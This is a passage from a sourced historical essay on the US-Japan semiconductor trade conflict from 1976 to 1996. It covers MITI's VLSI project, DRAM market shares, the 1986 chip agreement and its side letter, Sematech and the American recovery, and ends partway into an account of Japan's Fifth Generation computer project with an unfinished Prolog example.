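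Many Americans paid more attention to the Japanese government. In 1976 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) launched a four-year research project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means fitting far more circuits onto each chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba worked together on basic manufacturing techniques, such as drawing circuit patterns with an electron beam, and then competed to sell products. Estimates of the public money involved vary. *Chips in Japan* (Negrine, Findlay and Armstrong, 2025) gives about $150 million, Irwin gives $200 million plus interest-free loans, and CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* gives $300 million.

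CSIS, a Washington research institute, credits the project with helping Japan dominate the market. Negrine and colleagues call its contribution contested and add that companies did not send their best people to such joint projects. In a shorter account of the dispute, Irwin writes that people sympathetic to the American industry "wholly exaggerated" MITI's role. The timing partly supports him, because Japanese companies had won 40 per cent of the 16K market before the project ended. The project could have helped more with the 64K and 256K chips, which Japanese companies were the first to sell. But government money alone can't explain the result, because in 1986 the American government spent about ten times as much on semiconductor research as Japan's did, though mostly for defence.

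### How much of the market the United States had lost

Published market shares differ, partly because some count only merchant producers such as Intel, which sold chips to others. These figures leave out captive producers such as IBM and AT&T, which made chips mainly for their own equipment. In the mid-1980s IBM was thought to make nearly 25 per cent more chips than NEC, the next largest producer, so leaving it out makes the American position look much worse.

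| What the share measures | Date | American share | Japanese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K DRAM | 1979 | Not given | 40% | Irwin |
| 64K DRAM | End of 1981 | Not given | 70% | Irwin |
| 256K DRAM | 1982–86 | Not given | Over 80% | Irwin |
| All DRAM | 1978 | 70% | Under 30% | Irwin |
| All DRAM | 1986 | 20% | 75% | Irwin |
| All DRAM | 1987 | Not given | About 80% | Negrine and colleagues |
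| All chips, merchant producers | 1975 | Nearly 60% | 20% | Defense Science Board |
| All chips, merchant producers | 1986 (estimate) | Under 45% | Just over 45% | Defense Science Board |
| All chips, including captive producers | 1975 | 67% | 25% | Defense Science Board |
| All chips, including captive producers | 1986 | 50% | 39% | Defense Science Board |
| All chips | 1986 | Not given | 48% | Negrine and colleagues |

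The Defense Science Board's figures put Japan slightly ahead in 1986 among merchant producers, the companies that sold chips, but the United States was still well ahead if IBM and other captive producers, which made chips for their own use, are included. The board had reason to prefer the merchant figures, since military contractors bought most of their chips from those companies. Estimates of Japan's later peak share of the overall chip market also differ. The industry analyst Hutcheson, in *How Japan Lost its Semiconductor Industry*, puts it at 46 per cent in 1988, while CSIS gives 51 per cent for the same year.

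The board's most alarming figure was the fall in American merchant producers' share from nearly 100 per cent to less than 5. It applied this figure to DRAM in general in one passage and to the most advanced generation in another. The Cato Institute gives almost the same numbers for the American market alone, but Irwin puts Japan's share of that market at only about 20 per cent in the mid-1980s. On any of these measures, American companies had lost substantial market share in DRAM, though DRAM was only about 7 per cent of the American chip market in 1985.

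### The slump of 1985

American microcomputer shipments grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8 per cent in 1985. Chip makers had built capacity for continued growth. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 in early 1984 to 75 cents by mid-1985, and that of a 256K chip fell from $31 to $3. The DRAM market shrank by about 60 per cent in 1985. American merchant producers went from a pre-tax profit of over 14 per cent of sales in 1984 to a loss of almost 10 per cent, and cut about 55,000 jobs in the first nine months of 1985. Total American chip shipments fell again in 1986, to $15.8 billion from $19.1 billion two years earlier.

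Intel, which had sold the first 1K chips, gave up DRAM to concentrate on other products, as did AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor. Mostek went bankrupt. Fifteen American companies had made the 4K chip, but now only Texas Instruments and the much smaller Micron Technology made DRAM for sale. IBM and AT&T continued to make it for their own use.

Weaker demand contributed more than Japanese competition to American chip companies' losses in 1985. A federal working group, cited by Irwin, attributed three-quarters of the fall in their revenue that year to weaker demand and a quarter to lost market share. Japanese companies also lost money and laid off workers, but they stayed in the business, and the experience and investment that came with staying were likely to put them further ahead in the next generation of chips.

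### The chip makers go to Washington

The American chip industry had been warning about Japan for years. Five companies founded the Semiconductor Industry Association in 1977. When executives told Robert Strauss, President Carter's trade representative, that the Japanese were coming, he reportedly answered, "So?" In 1979 the International Trade Commission, the federal agency that investigates harm from imports, concluded that the American industry could keep its lead. In 1982 Reagan's trade representative advised the association not to file a complaint, partly because the industry still looked healthy. These officials had some evidence for their views, but they underestimated how fast the lead in DRAM could shift.

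In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association filed a petition under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. The association said American companies had 83 per cent of their home market, 55 per cent of Europe's and only 11 per cent of Japan's. Their share in Japan had barely changed in ten years, although Japan had removed its formal restrictions in 1975. The association blamed informal barriers and government policy, and wanted comparable access to Japanese customers and an end to dumping.

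The low share in Japan was suspicious but did not prove that there were trade barriers. Economists in the administration pointed out that the association had not identified any current government barrier. Japan's largest chip buyers were also its largest chip makers. By the association's own numbers, foreign companies had nearly 20 per cent of the Japanese market, excluding chips that companies made for themselves.

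American companies also disagreed over trade action against Japan. Intel and AMD supported a draft of the petition that included a threat to limit imports, but IBM and other large buyers had the threat removed. Makers of chip-making equipment opposed the petition because Japanese factories were their best customers. Micron, which sold little besides memory, filed its own dumping complaint ten days later.

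The chip makers' best-known supporters in Congress were California's two senators, Republican Pete Wilson and Democrat Alan Cranston. Cranston arranged meetings with Secretary of State George Shultz, who was apparently impressed by charts showing the low American share of the Japanese market. In May 1986 the House voted 408 to 5 to recommend action if Japan did not open its market. In March 1987, after the two governments had signed a chip agreement, the Senate voted 93 to 0 for Wilson's resolution calling on the administration to make Japan comply.

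Chips were part of a wider quarrel over trade. In March 1985 the Senate voted 92 to 0 for a non-binding resolution asking Reagan to retaliate against Japan's trade barriers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Trade Barriers Stir Congress to Anger*. In July the Republican-led Senate Finance Committee approved a bill that would order him to act, according to its *Requiring the President to Respond to Unfair Trade Practices of Japan* (1985). Support was much narrower for Democrat Richard Gephardt's plan to force countries that traded unfairly to cut their surpluses with the United States by 10 per cent a year. It passed the House in 1987 by 218 to 214, with the unions in favour and the Chamber of Commerce against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*.

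### What Americans read and heard about Japan

Some of the most influential writing about Japan was admiring. Mercatus Center's *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse* traces the fascination with Japan to Ezra Vogel's surprise 1979 bestseller, *Japan as Number One*, which urged Americans to learn from Japanese institutions. In 1982 Chalmers Johnson credited MITI with much of Japan's growth, and Ira Magaziner and Robert Reich proposed an industrial policy for the United States. These writers' case for copying MITI and the chip makers' complaint of unfair competition both depended on MITI being effective.

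In "The Danger from Japan", a 1985 New York Times Magazine article, Theodore White described Japanese exports as a continuation of the Second World War and accused Japan of "dismantling American industry". Some politicians were cruder. The Republican senator John Danforth called the Japanese "leeches", and the Democratic congressman Jack Brooks said Truman should have dropped four atomic bombs on Japan instead of two.

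In 1987 several members of Congress smashed Japanese electronics with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, as the Mercatus Center recounts. Bestselling books and political stunts like this one are weak evidence of what most Americans thought.

### From memory chips to weapons

In December 1985 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board whether American forces were becoming dependent on foreign chips. The board's task force, led by Norman Augustine, president of the arms manufacturer Martin Marietta, finished its report a year later, and the Pentagon released it in February 1987.

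The task force argued that the United States relied on better technology to win because the Soviet Union and its allies had larger forces. Electronics gave the biggest military advantage, and electronics depended on semiconductors. To lead in semiconductors, a country had to make them competitively in large volumes, and only commercial customers bought enough to support that. American companies were losing the commercial market, so technological leadership would soon move abroad along with production. American weapons would then depend on foreign chips, which the task force considered unacceptable.

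The point about commercial customers was well supported. The Pentagon accounted for less than 10 per cent of the chip market by sales and about 3 per cent by quantity, so its own purchases could not sustain an advanced industry. The inference from DRAM to semiconductors as a whole was less certain. The board considered DRAM the chip that set the pace for the others and thought production of microprocessors and other devices was very likely to follow it abroad. But it acknowledged that the United States still led in microprocessors and custom logic chips, although Japan was catching up.

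Evidence of existing dependence was mixed. A survey of ten Air Force space systems found that only about 3 per cent of their chip types were foreign, though some of those were critical. The board believed that in the newest systems about to enter service, up to several tens of per cent of the chips were made, or packaged and tested, abroad. Another study found 16 foreign components in one air-to-air missile and concluded that losing them would stop production for up to 18 months. All the memory chips in the most advanced Cray supercomputers, which the military used for intelligence work, were Japanese. The board admitted that dependence was much lower than many experts had projected, and attributed this to the age of the designs, most of which dated from when American companies still led.

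Dependence is dangerous only if the supplier might cut off or delay deliveries and the buyer cannot find a replacement in time. Japan was an ally, and as the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war* points out, the military worry was about reliance on foreign suppliers, not an attack by Japan. The board thought Japanese companies were more likely to keep their best chips for their own computers and sell Americans the previous generation. It also feared that the Soviet Union, which it judged to be about five years behind in chip production, could obtain advanced technology more easily if that technology moved overseas. Both were plausible, but the report contained little evidence that either was happening. Within the government, the CIA worried about dependence, while one faction in the Pentagon wanted to keep buying cheap chips from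 Japan.

The task force mainly proposed a manufacturing institute run by American companies, with about $200 million a year from the Pentagon. The task force's advisers included Robert Noyce of Intel and executives from Texas Instruments, Motorola and IBM, whose companies stood to benefit. Augustine and Noyce appeared at the same Senate hearing on 3 March 1987, where Noyce spoke for the Semiconductor Industry Association (U.S. Senate, *Issues Confronting the Semiconductor Industry*, 1987). But the task force also blamed American companies for weak long-term research and past quality problems.

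Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our Endangered Industrial Base* repeated the warning and called for more public attention to it. McCarten, in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, agreed that dependence was a danger but thought the Pentagon was the wrong organisation to rescue the industry. By September the companies' proposed consortium was called Sematech, and Congress was still deciding whether to help pay for it, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (1987).

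The same fears stopped Fujitsu from buying Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the companies that had developed the integrated circuit. Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 per cent of Fairchild in October 1986, but withdrew in March 1987 after Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected. The officials were worried about Japan's growing strength in chips and wanted leverage in the trade dispute. Foreign ownership alone can't have been the problem, because Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company.

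### Dumping and the forecast of Japanese dominance

In April 1986 the Commerce Department concluded that Japanese companies were dumping 64K chips in the United States, and that a fair price would have been about 21 per cent higher on average. But it had based the fair price on its own estimate of costs plus a minimum profit of 8 per cent, so the finding did not show that the companies were losing money on each sale. The one Japanese company that supplied profit figures the department could verify had earned more than that minimum in the first half of 1985.

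A company may sell below cost without trying to destroy its rivals. In the learning example, a company that starts selling at $6 when its chips cost $10 to make will lose money until it has made about 5 million, and can profit after that. The low price may still drive others out of business, but so could a new factory or a better yield. Two members of the International Trade Commission rejected their colleagues' view that imports had injured the American industry. They pointed out that Japanese chips had fallen from 29 per cent of American consumption of 64K chips in 1983 to under 14 per cent in 1985. Those figures understate the competition, because DRAM had a world price and extra Japanese production anywhere could lower it in the United States. The Defense Science Board thought there was evidence of dumping, but that dumping was probably not the main cause of the American decline.

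The board was more confident about the future, and expected Japanese companies to use their strength in chips to dominate computers and telecommunications. It called this perhaps its most ominous conclusion. Heavy investment, better quality and an early start on each generation were good reasons to expect Japan to stay strong in DRAM for several years, but weaker grounds for a forecast about computers, where design and software mattered more and American companies still had an advantage. Vogel had warned in 1979 that Japan would find growth harder once it had caught up and that South Korea and Taiwan would become stronger competitors. By 1987 Korean companies were already making some DRAM.

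## What Washington did about Japanese chips, and why American firms recovered, 1986–1996

By the spring of 1986 Japanese chip makers faced possible American duties on three groups of memory chips, as well as sanctions over access to their home market. Micron's dumping complaint covered 64K DRAM. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor had filed another over EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. The Commerce Department had opened a third case, on DRAM of 256K and above, without waiting for a company to ask. Irwin recounts that Clyde Prestowitz, the official who proposed this case, wanted "shock treatment" to strengthen the American bargaining position. In March the department announced preliminary dumping margins that averaged about 40 per cent on the larger DRAMs and reached 188 per cent on some EPROMs.

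MITI, the Japanese trade ministry, first offered to set minimum prices for exports to the United States. The Semiconductor Industry Association refused, because Japanese companies could have gone on selling cheaply everywhere else. MITI then offered to have Japan's five largest chip buyers get 20 per cent of their chips from American suppliers by 1990. The association refused that too, since it would have raised the American share of the whole Japanese market to only about 13 per cent. In late June an American negotiator told the Japanese that the US cabinet was ready to retaliate, which was apparently a bluff. The two sides settled shortly before midnight on 30 July and signed the agreement on 2 September.

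### What the agreement said

Each Japanese exporter had to report its costs and American sales to the Commerce Department. To stop dumping in the United States, the department used these figures to calculate a minimum price for each company every quarter, so an efficient company could still undercut a less efficient one. According to The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024), exporters also had to send MITI cost and price data for each product.

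Under the agreement, Japan's government promised to take "appropriate actions" against low-priced exports to the United States, but only to "monitor" prices elsewhere. American officials thought it had promised to stop dumping everywhere, but MITI later denied having made that promise.

The most disputed part of the agreement was in a secret side letter, which The World and Japan's *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986) reproduces. In it the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. The government said it thought this could happen and would welcome it, but that the result depended on competition and on the efforts of sellers, buyers and both governments. In May, Clayton Yeutter, the American trade representative, had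 explicitly asked for 20 per cent.

Keeping the letter secret let both governments deny that they had divided up a market. Secrecy was less useful to the Americans once they wanted to enforce the letter, because they could not produce it in public. Yeutter's office even withheld it from other American agencies, although the Financial Times had already printed part of it.

### From price floors to tariffs

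The Commerce Department based its first price floors on old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. This shocked computer makers, who had thought the dumping margins were a bargaining tool and now warned that they might have to move production abroad. The next quarter's floors were lower, but chips remained cheaper in Asia. Traders reportedly flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border by car. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, enough to save a buyer more than $40,000 if each was $2 cheaper.

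MITI could raise export prices only by reducing supply. It published forecasts to guide companies towards lower output, and companies that ignored them could wait longer for export licences. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 per cent cut in DRAM production. The Semiconductor Industry Association then accused the ministry of creating artificial shortages, although the association had demanded the higher prices that the cuts were meant to produce. Prestowitz, who had favoured a tough line, acknowledged that the United States was in effect asking for "a government-led cartel".

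Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market had barely risen, from 8.5 per cent just before the agreement to 8.6 per cent in the second half of 1986. Japanese companies had had only a few months to change suppliers, but the Reagan administration feared losing credibility in Congress. It also had evidence of continued dumping in other countries. In March 1987 the CIA lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling DRAM in Hong Kong below the price floor, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators.

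On 17 April Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 per cent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, but not on chips. Officials had picked products where tariffs would hurt the main Japanese chip makers but Americans could mostly buy from other suppliers. They attributed $135 million to Japanese dumping of chips in other countries and $165 million to foreign firms' lack of progress in selling chips in Japan. Reagan lifted the tariffs tied to dumping in two steps by November, but those tied to sales in Japan lasted until 1991.

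The tariffs made Japanese companies follow MITI's instructions more closely, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased. The American industry's remedy had increased the ministry's power over Japanese companies, which the industry had long complained about. By the autumn of 1987 dumping had stopped in the United States and mostly stopped elsewhere. The European Community objected to paying higher prices because of a deal between the United States and Japan. In 1988 it won a ruling under world trade rules against Japan's monitoring of exports to third countries, and a year later it negotiated its own minimum prices.

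### Who gained and who paid

DRAM prices usually fall quickly after a new chip appears, but the price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Tech Monitor published a defence of the agreement that blamed the industry's usual cycle, which had also produced shortages in 1975, 1980 and 1984. It argued that abolishing the price floors would not increase supply, because prices were already above them.

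This is partly right. Irwin also thinks the main cause was a surge in demand for computers, but he adds that MITI's earlier cuts had discouraged companies from building factories. EPROMs had price floors too, but their prices did not jump as DRAM prices did. American companies had never left the EPROM market, so Japanese ones had much less power to raise prices. American DRAM prices stayed well above the estimated floors even after MITI began to interfere less in 1989. That fits the suspicion that Japanese companies had learned from the agreement to restrain output together, though it does not prove it.

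Japanese companies made an estimated $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit DRAM in 1988, money they could spend on research and new factories. The main American winners were the two remaining merchant producers, Texas Instruments and Micron. DRAM brought in as much as 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profits that year, and Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

American buyers paid for the agreement. Irwin cites a rough calculation by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American chip makers gained $260 million, foreign chip makers gained $835 million and American buyers lost $1.2 billion, so buyers lost more than four dollars for each dollar that American chip makers gained. Another rough estimate suggests that the agreement eliminated one job in computer manufacturing for every DRAM job it saved.

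Computer makers had been poorly organised in 1986, but in 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a lobby to oppose the agreement. The trade representative's office told the computer makers and chip makers to settle their differences. In October 1990 the two groups proposed dropping the price floors, keeping the 20 per cent target and allowing another year to reach it. The new agreement of June 1991 largely followed their proposal. It included the target in the public text, with a statement that the target was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor.

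At a Senate Finance Committee (1991) hearing, Senator Max Baucus said the first agreement had stopped dumping but left the foreign share of Japan's market far short of the 20 per cent target. That share was 13.4 per cent in early 1991. To almost everyone's surprise, it reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992, before slipping to nearly 18 per cent by mid-1993. Irwin attributes the gradual rise to pressure from MITI and American companies' greater efforts in Japan, helped at the end by a weak Japanese economy. Sales by product give little support to the idea that the share rose simply because Japanese buyers wanted more of what Americans made best.

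So the target probably increased American sales, but that does not show that Japan had been unfairly keeping foreign chips out. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"* shows how arbitrary the demand looked in Japan. In its account, the Americans wanted 20 per cent because Japanese companies had that share of the American market.

### Korea's opportunity

The agreement restrained only Japanese companies, so higher DRAM prices also helped their competitors. The Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai were already entering the business, and Irwin thinks the high prices sped up their entry. Bown writes that companies in South Korea and Taiwan took advantage of the restrictions on Japan.

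In April 1992 Micron accused the Koreans of dumping too. The Commerce Department's preliminary dumping margins, which relied on Micron's information, were 87 per cent for Samsung, 52 per cent for Goldstar and 6 per cent for Hyundai. South Korea offered to settle by monitoring export prices, cutting its own chip tariff and promising measurable growth in sales of American chips. Washington had spent years trying to get much the same terms from Japan. But Micron opposed a deal because it expected high duties to protect it, and the department sided with it. Once the Korean companies had supplied their own cost data, the margins fell to 0.7 per cent for Samsung and 5 per cent for Goldstar, while Hyundai's rose slightly to 7 per cent. By 1995 Samsung was selling more DRAM than any other company in the world.

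### Sematech

Sematech, the manufacturing research consortium that grew out of the alarm over Japanese chips, began work in August 1987. Its 14 founding members included companies that made chips to sell, such as Intel, AMD, Micron, Motorola, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments, and others that made them partly or wholly for their own use, such as IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard. Only American-owned companies could join.

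Sematech's budget was about $200 million a year. The Pentagon paid up to half through ARPA, the research agency created after Sputnik, and the member companies paid the rest. Each member owed 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $20 million in chip sales would therefore have owed 5 per cent of them, while one with $3 billion would have owed 0.5 per cent. Small companies such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they could not afford the fees, or spare their best engineers for a year or more at Sematech's plant in Austin, Texas.

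At first Sematech bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it on its own production line, which never made chips for sale, and passed the results to its members. One early goal was to shrink the width of the lines on a chip from 0.8 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Around 1990 it began to spend more on helping American equipment makers develop better machines. It spent less than $30 million on projects with those companies in 1989, and about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991.

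Micron and LSI Logic left Sematech in 1992, and Harris left in 1993. They complained that it had given up developing advanced production processes in order to hand cash to equipment companies. Some outsiders objected to a rule that equipment makers could not sell machines developed with Sematech's help to non-members for a year, which made companies outside the consortium wait for technology that their taxes had helped pay for. Sematech dropped this rule in late 1991.

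### Did Sematech work?

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two explanations of what Sematech did. The first is that it committed its members to research into better processes, on which companies may spend less than would be good for the industry because rivals can copy the results. Members' total research spending should then have gone up, and there would be a case for public money. The second is that it let members share experiments they had each been paying for separately. If ten companies each spend $10 million on testing a machine, they could share one test and save $90 million without learning any less. Total spending should then have gone down, and members would have had good reason to cooperate without a subsidy.

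The study used accounts from 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, including six of Sematech's members. Before 1988 the members spent 10.5 per cent of their sales on research and the other companies 7.4 per cent. Afterwards the two groups were almost level, at 11.4 and 11.3 per cent. Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each company's age and past spending, lasting differences between companies, and industry-wide changes each year. They estimated that membership had reduced research spending by 1 to 1.8 per cent of sales, or about $300 million a year in total, and concluded that members had mostly been sharing research.

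This result is compatible with the 1992 judgement of the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, that Sematech was a success, although Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* contrasted the two. If members learned as much while spending $300 million less, the consortium was efficient, and the finding weakens only the case for subsidising it.

The estimate itself is fragile. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that two sets of figures had been switched and that one estimate of research spending was a hundred times too large. Many of the non-members were also poor comparisons, since 12 of the 71 companies did not make or design chips. The six members all made a broad range of chips. When the paper compared them only with similar companies, it still found a cut in research spending, but the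 cut could have been due to chance. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data did not make the answer clearer. Flamm and Wang think Sematech probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but that this does not show whether the subsidy was worthwhile. Sharing early research can, for example, let companies afford later projects that none would have started alone.

Flamm and Wang also describe John Horrigan's study of how share prices reacted to Sematech's technical announcements. Members that made both chips and computers or other systems gained, while members that made only chips gained little. Companies outside the consortium also seemed to gain somewhat, which suggests that Sematech produced some benefits its members could not keep to themselves.

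The evidence is stronger for supporters' claim that Sematech helped the equipment makers. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* credits it with strengthening them through funded research, and executives at member companies told the General Accounting Office that they had begun to buy more American equipment because of Sematech. *Who's Up in the Chip Wars?* (Mehuron, 1996) reports that American companies regained the lead in chip-making equipment after 1990 and had 49.7 per cent of the world market in 1995, to Japan's 42.9 per cent.

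The timing fits, but the suppliers also had other reasons to recover. Microprocessors need more layers of wiring than memory chips do, so the growth in microprocessors favoured American equipment makers, which were good at making the machines that connect those layers. Most of Flamm and Wang's estimates showed an increase in research spending by suppliers that worked with Sematech, but all were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

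Perhaps the best evidence that Sematech was useful is that its members contributed more after federal funding ended in 1996 than they had before. By 1999 the consortium had admitted foreign chip makers and renamed itself International Sematech. The members' higher contributions show that Sematech was worth the cost to them after 1996, but not whether they would have started it without public money.

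### How American chip makers came back

The American share of the world market for chips sold to other companies reached its lowest point in 1988. Mehuron estimates that it had risen to 43 per cent by 1995, compared with 37 per cent for Japan. Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, told Time during the recovery that people had given the industry up for dead.

Part of the recovery came from better manufacturing. American companies copied Japanese methods of quality control, and their yields rose from 60 per cent in 1986 to 84 per cent in 1991, while Japanese yields rose from 75 to 93 per cent. If wafers cost the same to process in both countries, a working American chip cost 25 per cent more than a Japanese one in 1986 and 11 per cent more in 1991. American companies were still behind, so better manufacturing can explain how they stopped losing ground but not how they took the lead.

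*Strategy and Circumstance* (Langlois and Steinmueller, 1999) argues that American companies benefited mainly from a shift in demand towards things they already did well. Microprocessors and other logic chips need elaborate design and sell for high prices. In 1996 American companies had 72 per cent of world production of microprocessors and related chips, with Intel alone at 43 per cent, while Japanese companies had 21 per cent. Personal computers drove much of the growth in demand, and computers' share of chip sales rose from 40 per cent in 1989 to 50 per cent in 1996.

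A country can regain the lead in this way without winning back any product it has lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world spends $50 billion on memory chips and $50 billion on logic chips, and that American companies have 10 per cent of the memory market and 70 per cent of the logic market. Their overall share is 40 per cent. If spending then rises to $75 billion on memory and $150 billion on logic, their overall share rises to 50 per cent, even though their share of each market has not changed.

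American firms might not have recovered if DRAM had been as important as the Defense Science Board believed when it predicted that other chips would follow it abroad. Many American chip makers also feared that they could not perfect new manufacturing processes without DRAM, but they learned by making logic chips and more specialised memory. As sales of personal computers grew, companies made enough microprocessors to improve their processes on them. Intel also benefited from concentrating on fewer products. Langlois and Steinmueller think luck mattered at least as much as strategy.

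The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu* summarises a study which found that fragmentation had helped the American industry recover, though this was another common criticism of it, made by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology commission in 1989. Many small companies could try different designs at once, and more of them started up in the mid-1980s, when the industry seemed to be in its worst trouble, than at any other time. They did not each need a factory, because new "foundries", many of them in East Asia, made chips to other companies' designs. Meanwhile, Korean companies competed with Japanese ones in memory, the product Japan depended on most.

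Japan's slump and the strong yen also contributed, though it is hard to say how much. The dollar fell sharply in the mid-1980s, which made American chips cheaper abroad, and Irwin and Klenow cite this as one reason not to credit Sematech with the recovery. But the strong yen also raised the dollar value of Japanese companies' domestic sales, which for a time made their world market share look larger. Japan's slump began only in the 1990s, after the American share had started to recover.

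### Open competition or industrial policy?

Frey argues in *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025) that the United States pulled ahead through open competition, "not because Japan stumbled". Antitrust pressure led IBM to separate its software from its computers in 1968, which made room for companies such as Microsoft, and the break-up of AT&T in 1984 opened up telecommunications just before the internet spread. New companies could raise money on the stock market rather than sell themselves to larger ones, and they used suppliers across Asia instead of trying to match Japan's scale at home. Japan's close-knit business groups were good at improving existing products but kept newcomers out. Frey therefore warns the United States against responding to China with protection and favours for particular companies.

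American chip firms recovered mainly because of design, new companies and the personal computer. The price floors on Japanese chips hindered the recovery by raising costs for the American computer makers whose growth created the demand for microprocessors.

But some of Frey's evidence is weaker than it looks. He compares 2,271 American antitrust cases with six in Japan over the same 42 years, but the six are criminal prosecutions, while the American figure covers antitrust cases in general. He also says tariff walls did not beat Japan, without discussing the 1986 agreement, the 1987 tariffs or Sematech. And open competition did not win in memory chips, where the companies that overtook Japan's were large Korean industrial groups that invested heavily in factories, much as the Japanese had done.

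The American strengths that Frey admires also came partly from government purchases. In 1962 the government bought every integrated circuit that American companies sold at home, and in 1965 it still accounted for 55 per cent of sales by value. Supplying military and space programmes gave companies the experience they needed to make chips cheaply enough for computers. By 1978 the government's share had fallen to 10 per cent, so its purchases help explain where American skills came from but not why the industry recovered after 1986.

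The case for industrial policy in the 1980s is harder to make. Time listed protectionist trade policy among the causes of the comeback, alongside new products and better manufacturing. The agreement helped some companies. American chip makers' share prices rose unusually on several days in 1986 and 1987 when there was news about it. Micron might not have survived without it, and its price floors on EPROMs protected Intel and AMD while they moved to other products. It also helped American companies sell more in Japan. But Intel had left DRAM before the agreement and did not return when prices rose, and the microprocessor boom did not depend on Japanese memory prices. Sematech cost less, at most about $800 million of public money over eight years, and probably did some good. Neither policy seems large enough to explain most of the recovery.

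### What did not come back

A main purpose of the trade policy had been to save DRAM production, but none of the American companies that had stopped making DRAMs for sale started again. In June 1989 Intel, AMD, Hewlett-Packard and three others put up $50,000 each to plan a joint DRAM company called U.S. Memories. IBM also supported it, but it collapsed the following January because it had too little money and large buyers such as Apple and Sun would not commit to buying its chips. The table shows Langlois and Steinmueller's sales figures for the ten largest DRAM makers, grouped by country.

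| Companies | Sales in 1995 | Share | Sales in 1996 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan (NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi, Fujitsu) | $17.2 billion | 42% | $11.0 billion | 44% |
| South Korea (Samsung, Hyundai, LG, formerly Goldstar) | $13.0 billion | 32% | $9.1 billion | 36% |
| United States (Texas Instruments, Micron) | $5.7 billion | 14% | $3.2 billion | 13% |
| Others | $5.0 billion | 12% | $1.9 billion | 7% |

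Even these figures overstate how much memory was made in the United States, because Texas Instruments produced its DRAM in Japan. They also show how risky the business was, with DRAM sales falling by almost 40 per cent in a single year. American companies suffered less than Japanese and Korean ones because they depended less on DRAM.

Chip manufacturing as a whole was still growing in the United States in the mid-1990s. Employment in the industry grew by 18 per cent between 1993 and 1995, and companies planned 14 new American factories for 1997, compared with four in 1992. But Asian countries added capacity faster. American Compass's *A Guide to the Semiconductor Industry* (2021), which makes the case for industrial policy, reports that the American share of world chip-making capacity had fallen by two-thirds since 1990, leaving the country in fifth place.

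That year a federal commission on AI warned that the United States was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for the most advanced chips. The Defense Science Board had predicted this dependence in 1987, but it had expected American companies to lose their technological lead along with their factories. Instead, many were designing advanced chips and paying companies in Taiwan and South Korea to make them.

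## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the American response, 1981–1993

In October 1981, while Japanese companies were taking the lead in memory chips, Japan announced a national project to develop a new kind of computer for the 1990s, as Warren recounts in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (1982). MITI, the trade ministry, called it the fifth generation, after machines built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large-scale integrated circuits. Its designers wanted it to reason from stored knowledge, as a human expert does, and to communicate with people in ordinary language.

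### What Japan planned

MITI and private companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in 1982 to run the project. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, visited the institute and wrote in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that it had about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35. Japanese computer companies had lent each of them for three years.

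In Kahaner's *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (1993), Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's researchers, describes a plan that allowed three years for basic technology, four for small and medium-sized subsystems, and three for a prototype with about 1,000 processors. The prototype had to make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule.

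MITI spent about 8 billion yen on the first stage, 22 billion on the second and just under 25 billion on the third, which it extended by a year. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) converts the total to $417 million, using a rate of 130 yen to the dollar. At the early 1980s rate of roughly 240 yen, the first stage cost only about $33 million.

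Accounts of MITI's aims differ. *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) says the ministry hoped to follow its success in memory chips by taking over the computer industry, and to show that Japan could do more than copy. Furukawa says officials wanted to move from catching up to contributing to world science. Both could be true. MITI invited foreign researchers to take part and held international conferences on the results, which suggests it was not trying to take other countries by surprise.

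### The bet on logic programming

In most programming languages, the programmer spells out the steps the computer should take. In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer looks for a chain of them that answers a question. ICOT began with Prolog, a European language of this kind. A complete Prolog program can be three lines long:

```
parent(aiko, ben).
parent(ben, chie).
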